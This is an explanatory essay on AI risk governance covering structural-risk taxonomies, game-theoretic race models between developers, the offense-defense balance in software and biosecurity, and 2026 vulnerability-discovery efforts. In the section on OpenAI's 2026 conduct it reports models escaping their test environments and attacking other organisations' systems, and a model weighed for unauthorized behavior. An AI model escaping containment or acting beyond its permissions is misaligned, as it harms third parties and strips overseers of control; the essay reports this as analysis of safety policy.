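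Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tried to turn the perspective into a classification with three categories. *Antecedent structural causes* are social conditions that lead to a risk from AI, such as the custom among programmers of publishing their work, which can spread unsafe models. *Antecedent AI system causes* are cases where the technology comes first, as when better tracking of missiles weakens deterrence. *Deleterious feedback loops* are harmful cycles that reinforce themselves. In Kilian's example, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. A black market in chips followed, and China sped up its effort to make them.

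Kilian admits that the order of causes is something of a "chicken-and-egg problem". He also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the third category differs from the other two only in degree. The second category includes the use of AI to design a biological weapon, which most people would call misuse. The scheme helps describe how a risk develops, but it does not separate structural risks from other AI risks.

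### What a laboratory and an international panel did with the idea

By 2025 Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and the idea appears in a paper he co-wrote there, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper names four areas of risk. It keeps misuse and divides accidents into *misalignment*, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and *mistakes*, in which the system does not know its outputs will be harmful. The fourth area is structural risks, which come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems. In these cases, changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm. A figure in the paper includes the phrase "no single agent is at fault", which is close to what Shah had told Krueger two years earlier.

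Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas by the kind of remedy each needs. They say the areas are not a categorization, because they overlap and leave some risks out. They set structural risks aside because each one tends to need its own approach, and the remedies often involve new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. This is a reasonable limit for a technical plan, and they describe governance as at least as important as the technical work. They also expect better alignment techniques to help with governance, since regulators could then require models to follow standards that are hard to state precisely.

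Their broad list of structural risks includes AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a gradual handover of political and economic decisions to AI, dictatorships that surveillance makes permanent, and the possible mistreatment of conscious AI systems. Some of these fit poorly with their own description of structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, since a dictator who spies on opponents to stay in power does so deliberately. The category seems to have become a catch-all for large social problems that a developer's engineers can't fix.

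*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which correspond roughly to misuse, accidents and structural risks. Its section on systemic risks covers only effects on jobs and on *human autonomy*, people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them. Sam Manning of GovAI was one of the report's writers, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it.

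The report defines systemic risks in two slightly different ways. In the introduction, they result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In the glossary, they arise from the way AI changes behavior, organizations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". If a popular medical chatbot gave a million people the same bad advice, the harm would fit the first definition but probably not the second. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. This is almost the reverse of the glossary's definition.

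The differences become clearer when each definition is applied to the essay's two main examples.

| Source | What the term covers | The Uber crash | Fear of losing nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | How AI shapes incentives, and how incentives shape AI | Yes | Yes |
| Kilian | Dynamics that arise as people develop and use AI within a wider social and technical system | Yes, with a structural cause | Yes, with an AI system as the cause |
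| Shah and colleagues | Harms that changing one person or system would not have prevented | No, since an attentive operator could have prevented it | Probably |
| Bengio and colleagues | Risks from how AI changes behavior, organizations or society | Outside the report's scope, although it treats over-reliance on AI as systemic | Fits the definition, but has no section |

Neither official use of the term covers much of the essay's second half, which is about how incentives make AI less safe. The same documents discuss such problems, but not under "structural" or "systemic" risks. Shah and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk of mistakes. In their chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. They also describe how a fault in one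 widely used model could spread through health care, finance and education at once.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Researchers can measure some of the effects one at a time. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without AI after several months of working with it. They also cite studies comparing employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The combined effect is much harder to measure. Small losses of autonomy might build up across the economy and politics until they passed some threshold, but Bengio and colleagues call this highly speculative and say that methods for detecting such effects are lacking.

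Kilian proposes a Structural Risk Index and computer simulations in which many artificial actors respond to one another. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, also prefers simulation for quantitative work, but mainly uses ideas from complex systems research to explain how people could come to depend too heavily on AI. Simulations can show that certain rules of behavior lead to a dangerous spiral, but establishing whether real governments and companies follow those rules requires evidence from outside the model.

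Clarke and Whittlestone ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, a question that is easier to study. For self-driving cars, researchers could compare crash rates before and after a state made companies liable for their test vehicles. No such record exists for nuclear war, so estimates of AI's effect on it will depend much more on theory.

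## How competition between developers changes safety

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to study, so they have used game theory to model how competition would affect safety under stated assumptions. One of the earliest models came from the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

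### A race in which caution costs points

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works safely is the winning team's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, and at *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Skimping on safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so it matters less as *µ* grows, and capability usually decides the race when *µ* is large.

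Armstrong and colleagues then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds danger in cases where it would have won anyway, which is a loss of *ε*/*n* with *n* equally placed teams. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if this value is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

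The formula also explains why adding teams can increase the danger. A team in a crowded race would probably lose even if it were careful, so it gives up less by taking a risk.

### Two teams, with numbers

Suppose two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2. Team A's capability is 1.5 and Team B's is 1.2. If neither team knows these values, the formula gives *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both take every precaution. Team A wins, and nothing goes wrong.

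If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *c*/2. Less capable teams choose less safety because they would otherwise be unlikely to win. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, A knows it leads by only 0.3. It lowers its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2, the most B could reach with no precautions. B has no reason to try to reach that score, since an AI built without precautions would be certain to cause a disaster. A wins again, this time with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

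Had B's capability been only 0.4, A could have taken every precaution and still won. Over all possible capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Two teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% |

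Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than in either of these cases, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs. They suggest merging teams and building trust between them. A promise to share profits, such as the Windfall Clause, would work similarly, by making it less painful to lose.

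### Rivals who are behind but not out of the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, models two states that gradually learn about a new military technology, moving by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has reached the second level, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster, which hurts both sides and is worse than losing. At the top level the danger disappears, which gives the states a reason to wait.

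Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rival states are and how likely the one that is behind is to succeed. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of success, that state holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a slim but real chance of success, it gambles. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In this case the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. The runner most tempted to cheat is one who can still win but only by cutting a corner, while those far behind give up and those level with the leader won't risk getting caught.

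An experiment with human players gives this some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people treat a risk they share with their rivals.

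In Stafford and colleagues' model, reducing enmity never increases the risk of disaster. They think this may be better than helping the laggard catch up, or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Their results might tempt other countries to do one or the other, but Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the results so broadly.

### When better safety buys more speed

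Making a technology safer can also encourage people to use it more recklessly, which economists call *risk compensation*. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the race is between two states with fairly low enmity, a leader and a laggard. The weaker version of the technology carries a 5 percent chance of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version carries a 21 percent chance, both states can hold off, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. But if research cuts the powerful version's risk to 16 percent, both states immediately use the most powerful technology they have. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. More research lowers it again, but even if the powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, the chance of disaster would still be just over 5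 percent.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers a tool for exploring the same problem among companies. It is based on a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, and the company decides how much of the improvement to put toward safety and how much toward performance.

A safety breakthrough can be wasted when a company still has room to increase its system's performance. Suppose, for illustration, that performance can't exceed 100 and the chance of disaster is proportional to performance. A fairly cautious company at 50 has a 10 percent chance of disaster, and a reckless company at 100 has a 20 percent chance. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. The cautious company could stay at 50 and cut its risk to 5 percent, but if competition pushes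 it to 100, its risk returns to 10 percent. The reckless company can't increase performance any further, so its risk falls from 20 to 10 percent.

Safety research therefore fails to lower total risk when companies can still raise performance, competition makes them do so, and the safety improvement is too small to outweigh the added risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, reaches the counterintuitive conclusion that small improvements may help most when companies don't care much about safety. Some research avoids this problem, such as methods that make weaker systems safer but don't work on stronger ones. Sharing an improvement only with the leading company can also reduce risk.

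It is unclear how often this happens. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk, because its model produces that result only under two restrictive assumptions. It is more plausible that competition would offset part of the benefit. The fixed limit of 100 also has no clear counterpart in real AI development, since each new generation of models moves the limit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) needs no such limit, because developers in its model divide a budget between safety and performance. The price of computing power affects how they divide it.

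### One winner and one shared disaster

Most of these models give a large prize to whoever finishes first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much this contest for leadership matters compared with the externality, the danger that labs impose on others. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a single rule that sets the pace for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 percent. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of that difference. The contest accounts for less if Gan removes the externality first, and its share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

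Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research, so the model isn't evidence that labs race this hard. But it makes the size of the prize a central question, and so far several companies have shared the prize. On a single day in September 2026, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors evidently thought both could prosper, but they could still be wrong about a later stage, when a small lead in AI research might grow quickly.

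Gan also runs a version of the one-agent test from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. But if every lab published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, because learning how strong a rival is can make a lab rush, whereas getting the rival's methods removes the rival's lead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

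The assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally matters less than it seems to. When Stafford and colleagues let the harm fall mainly on the state that caused it, their main results held, because each state still wanted to avoid losing. The assumption that the first disaster ends the game is more doubtful, since it means nobody in these models can learn from a small accident.

Other critics doubt that countries are racing. One, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the American race with China largely a fiction that people in the West promote and some companies profit from. On this view, the actual race is between companies, most of them American. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians use the idea of a race with China to resist regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate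 it, without burdening developers with European-style rules.

This criticism applies more to Stafford and colleagues' rival states than to Armstrong and colleagues' rival teams. Even if the criticism is correct, a government that wrongly believes it is in a race may cut the same corners on safety as one that really is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites journalists who found that President Biden's senior officials were privately preoccupied with keeping China from developing advanced AI first.

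### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives evidence on both sides. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. A company that gives up precautions to meet a deadline behaves much as the race models predict, and much as Uber did with its emergency brake.

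OpenAI then slowed down. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. Miranda reported a two-week pause in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). In late September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called this a delay, but Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that OpenAI would not release the model.

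OpenAI's reason fits the assumption that safety reduces performance. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Some safety work doesn't require this trade-off. A coding assistant that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so competition encourages that kind of safety.

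The decision to stop is harder to explain with a model in which developers know the danger from the start. The escape may have made OpenAI's managers think the technology was riskier than they had assumed. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a high enough risk makes waiting the best choice even for a competitor. Publicity may also have played a part, since OpenAI announced the decision on Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. A two-week pause probably puts little of a lead at risk, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if caution meant falling well behind.

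That meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it "a start". The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the model's starting level, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

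## How the balance between attack and defense changes as investment grows

In the race models, the disaster comes from the developer's own system. Other harms from AI would come from people who use it to attack, so the outcome would also depend on how defenders use the same technology. The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given what each side invests.

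Scholars of war have mostly treated this balance as a fixed feature of an era. For example, machine guns and barbed wire shifted it toward defense before the First World War. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more in a technology they already have. The question is relevant to AI, which can make it easy to do much more of what attackers and defenders already do, such as searching software for flaws.

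### A balance that depends on spending

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this assumes the ratio stays the same as spending grows, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. The definition also treats success as all or nothing, which doesn't suit a cyberattack that disrupts part of a country's infrastructure.

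They replace the single number with a *contest success function*, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success for any attacking investment *A* and defending investment *D*. They then measure the balance in two ways. The *ratio-for-success* is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments, such as one to one.

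Both measures can change as *D* grows. In *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, a measure rises at low levels of investment, favoring attackers, and falls at high levels, favoring defenders. For example, a wall along half a border does little because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending to close the gap makes the defense much more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line left out the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

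The phrase "offense-defense balance" has other meanings, including how much damage attacks do and how tempting it is to start a war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several such meanings and suggests that an overall verdict may not be very useful, because the aim is to shift the balance toward defense, wherever it stands now.

### Ground invasions

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of *N* points along a front. At most *M* troops can usefully fight at one point before they get in each other's way. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs *B* times as many troops at a point to break through. A long-standing rule of thumb sets *B* at 3. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its *D* troops evenly. The attacker packs *M* troops into one point after another until its *A* troops run out. If *a<sub>i</sub>*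 is the attacking force at point *i*, the force that gets through is

E[*S*] = the sum over all *N* points of max{0, *a<sub>i</sub>* − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*)}.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustration there are ten points, *B* is 2, and *M* is one unit of force. With equal armies, the formula gives these results:

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
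| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A small army can defend its line only thinly, so the attacker can concentrate troops against one point. At five units, the defender can hold every point with half the troops that can fit there, so the attacker can outnumber it by at most two to one at any point.

The model leaves out reinforcements and treats all points as alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the mechanism still holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, and that a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues predicts the same pattern. They also apply the same reasoning to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its forces over many beaches, but congestion on Sword Beach suggests the Allies were already close to the limit of how many troops they could concentrate in one place.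 Much larger armies on both sides would probably have helped the Germans, who could have guarded every likely landing site.

### Software flaws

A *zero day* is a flaw that the developers and users of a program don't know about. In the second model, a system has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gets a zero day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so

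E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

A simplified example gives the same curve. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. On average, the attacker finds 100 × *p* flaws and the defender misses a fraction 1 − *p* of those, which leaves 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that only the attacker has found. That is 9 flaws at *p* = 0.1, 25 at *p* = 0.5 and 9 again at *p* = 0.9. The number rises at first because two short lists of flaws can have little in common, and later falls because two nearly complete lists must mostly overlap.

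The ratio-for-success changes in the same way. To expect one zero day, an attacker has to find about 1.1 flaws if the defender has found 10, two if the defender has found 50, and ten if the defender has found 90.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defenders gain little from searching for flaws, because attackers seldom find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds at low levels of effort, but in their model it no longer holds when defenders can find most of the flaws.

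The average number of zero days can be misleading, however, because an attacker may need only one to get in. If both sides find each of the 100 flaws with 99 percent probability, the attacker holds one zero day on average and has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one. When one is enough, defenders become safe only once they have found almost all the flaws.

### What the result depends on

Continued investment can eventually favor defenders even if attackers are more skilled. Suppose attackers find each flaw with probability *p* and defenders find it with probability *p*/2. At *p* = 0.9, attackers then hold about 50 flaws, instead of the 9 they would hold if both sides were equally skilled. The number eventually falls if defenders keep investing, but only after attackers have found every flaw. Many defenders will not keep investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies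 the model to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. These organizations benefit when Apple or Google makes its products safer, but they often run so much software of their own that they must also invest. If they don't, *A* rises while *D* stays low, and they never reach the part of the curve that favors defense.

The model also assumes that defenders apply their patches. If a machine installs only half of them, 50 of the 100 flaws stay open even after both sides have found all of them. A machine that never updates is even more exposed, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch fixed. At *p* = 0.9, it is exposed to the 90 flaws the attackers found and up to 9 more that only the defenders found.

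Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that flaws run out and that nobody adds new ones during the search, although developers write new code all the time. Lohn and Jackson (2022) raise a deeper problem in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, where they model the rate of discovery as falling with time raised to some power. For basic *fuzzing*, which floods a program with inputs until it crashes, the exponent is about 3, so discoveries soon become rare and a faster tool simply finds the same flaws sooner. For groups of people it is about 0.4, so ten times as much searching finds about four times as many flaws, and the total keeps growing without limit. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools help defenders, while more inventive ones could do more harm than good. Today's AI systems are probably closer to the inventive kind, since they can read code and reason about it.

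The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws. If their tools found exactly the same ones, the attacker would have no zero days, whatever the value of *p*. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the flaws found by automated tools might well overlap more than those found by human experts.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an effect in the other direction, in which attackers' AI also makes defensive AI less effective. The benefit to the attacker includes a term |*δ*′(*a*)|*d*/*δ*(*a*), where *d* is the defender's investment in AI and *δ*(*a*) is how well that investment works once the attacker has invested *a*. The term grows with *d*, so a defender who relies heavily on AI gives the attacker more to undermine. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models don't include this effect.

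### Missiles, drones and automated search

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it can also occur without them. The case of missiles fired at a ship probably violates one of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Software flaws | Missiles fired at a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense superiority | An attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage | A patched flaw is useless | An intercepted missile does no damage |
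| Defensive saturation | With enough investment, the defender covers every point | The defender finds every flaw | Doubtful, since interceptors get in each other's way |
| Gap exploitation | At some lower investment, the attacker gets through somewhere | The defender misses some flaws | Some interceptors miss |
| Aggregative success | Overall success depends on success at the separate points | Each zero day counts | Each hit counts |

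If an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship and the defender fires *D* interceptors, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>, where *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose *P* is 80 percent and *Q* is 100 percent. If each side fires 10, the expected number of hits is two, and if each fires 100, it is 20, so more investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker.

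Drones may scale differently from missiles. A defending swarm could hover around its target, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers in turn, so it might fill the airspace in a way that missiles can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that growing investment in drones would favor attack at first and defense later. This pattern matters only if the main defense against drones is other drones rather than, for example, guns.

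New technology can create a new kind of conflict, change how well a given investment works, or increase the amount each side can invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars have neglected the last effect, and that AI will make it harder to ignore because programs cost so little to copy. They expected the early effect of automated flaw-finding to be ambiguous, since extra effort would at first favor attackers while overlapping discoveries would favor defenders. In the long run they expected defenders to win if they could find most flaws faster than developers added new ones. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term openings for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, on the grounds that AI makes attacks more efficient without making them more effective.

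Scholars disagree about whether an advantage for attackers makes war more likely, so Garfinkel and Dafoe do not claim that it does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper on GovAI's website, argues that a moderate advantage for attackers is worst for states, because deterrence then requires heavy spending on arms and the wars that break out are large. When attackers have a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and cheaper. By that reasoning, the peak of the curve need not be its most dangerous point.

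### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a discovery gives both attackers and defenders more to work with, so it also raises the question of which side gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers had borrowed their answer from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more. This is risky because the answer depends on whether an adequate defense exists and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. A software maintainer can fix a faulty line of code and send the fix to every user, but no patch can stop people from believing a cloned voice on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want AI researchers to learn from a wider range of fields and write their own policies.

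When its models discover a software flaw, Anthropic (2026) publishes information about it in stages. It first publishes a hash, a string of characters that commits the company to the details without revealing them. It adds the severity once the maintainers have the report, and names the project and the type of flaw only after the disclosure period ends. This suits flaws that someone can fix. A paper on how to build a better flaw-finding model is harder to handle, because no maintainer can fix the problem it creates.

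### Why installing patches is the slow part

Lohn and Jackson also model the race between patches and *exploits*, code that takes advantage of a flaw. In data from before 2022, about 80 percent of flaws had a patch by the time they became public, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. But after 100 days, only about half of all machines had installed patches for half of all flaws.

Writing patches faster would therefore help little. In the model, removing every delay in writing patches lowers the peak share of exposed machines by about 13 percent, while installing them five times faster lowers it by about 25 percent. If AI could write both patches and exploits instantly, about 30 percent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without either advance. Attackers would gain more because administrators would still have to test patches before trusting them, and Lohn and Jackson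 warn that an unreliable patch can be as bad as an attack.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also favors fast response. When attacks are very cheap in its model, the defender does best by spending all additional money on ending break-ins quickly and none on finding flaws. This cuts the defender's total cost to 4.10 in the model's units, compared with 6.57 when the money goes only to finding flaws.

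Phishing, in which emails trick people into letting attackers in, is less one-sided. Lohn and Jackson assume that an attacker wants one victim to click before anyone raises the alarm. With ordinary emails, the attacker's best plan is to send 26, for a 28 percent chance of success. If AI writes as convincingly as someone who has studied the victim, nine emails give an 84 percent chance. With much better automated detection, the attacker sends only two, and the chance falls back to 28 percent. A person could write that few emails by hand, so AI may change little for organizations that attackers already target. It is a bigger threat to smaller ones that were never worth the effort.

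### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

AI systems now find software flaws on a scale that was hypothetical in 2019. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws on its own. The company gave about 50 partners access so that they could repair critical software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May.

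Early access is meant to raise *D* before *A* catches up. In the example with 100 flaws, if defenders have found 90 when attackers have found 50, the attackers hold 5 zero days instead of 25. The advantage lasts only until comparable models become widely available, and it depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. By November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12 percent. If the defenders in the example fixed only 12 percent of the 90 flaws they found, the attackers would hold about 45. Defenders are probably doing better than that, since many reports are recent and the figures leave out repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products, although users may not install the patches that are published.

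VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), that is the number of entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. But KIberblick agrees that maintainers are carrying too much of the load. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, judging that they were not security flaws.

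VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. The low count isn't enough to show that, because it could also mean that defenders' head start had worked. It also covers only published flaws, while the zero days in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model are flaws that no defender has listed.

VulnCheck's data are more useful on overlap. Between early September and early November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. An earlier post by VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another team had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If different defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably find many of them too, and in the model this overlap helps defenders. Some of the duplicates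 may only reflect how long findings waited for review.

It is too early to tell whether the supply of flaws is running out. Epoch AI tracked serious flaws reported by 21 major software organizations and found that the June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the pre-Mythos record, though part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total for all software passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the 2025 figure. Defenders are clearly searching much harder. A fall in the number of new flaws found in code that AI had already searched would be evidence that the supply is running out.

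Organizations have less time to install patches before attackers can exploit a flaw. Lohn and Jackson's figure of 50 days for half of all exploits to appear predates models that can write exploits, so their scenario of instant exploits is now probably a better guide. Organizations have responded by rushing to patch. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

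In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, write for the Associated Press that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but Microsoft partly blamed a server upgrade, so hurried patching explains at most some of the outages. Even so, they illustrate the risk that a patch will break something. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this risk by assuming that a defender who finds a flaw removes it at once without causing other problems.

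### Whether biology follows the same pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future research, but their conditions suggest that these are harder to defend against than attacks on software. A vaccine reduces the danger from a virus but seldom eliminates it the way a patch removes a software flaw, and it has to reach people one at a time. There are also far too many possible pathogens for a defender to prepare a treatment for each one. If a disease spreads easily, a single gap in the defenses may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

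Giving defenders the best AI model first may also achieve less in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence, and they treat how to steer the balance as an open question.

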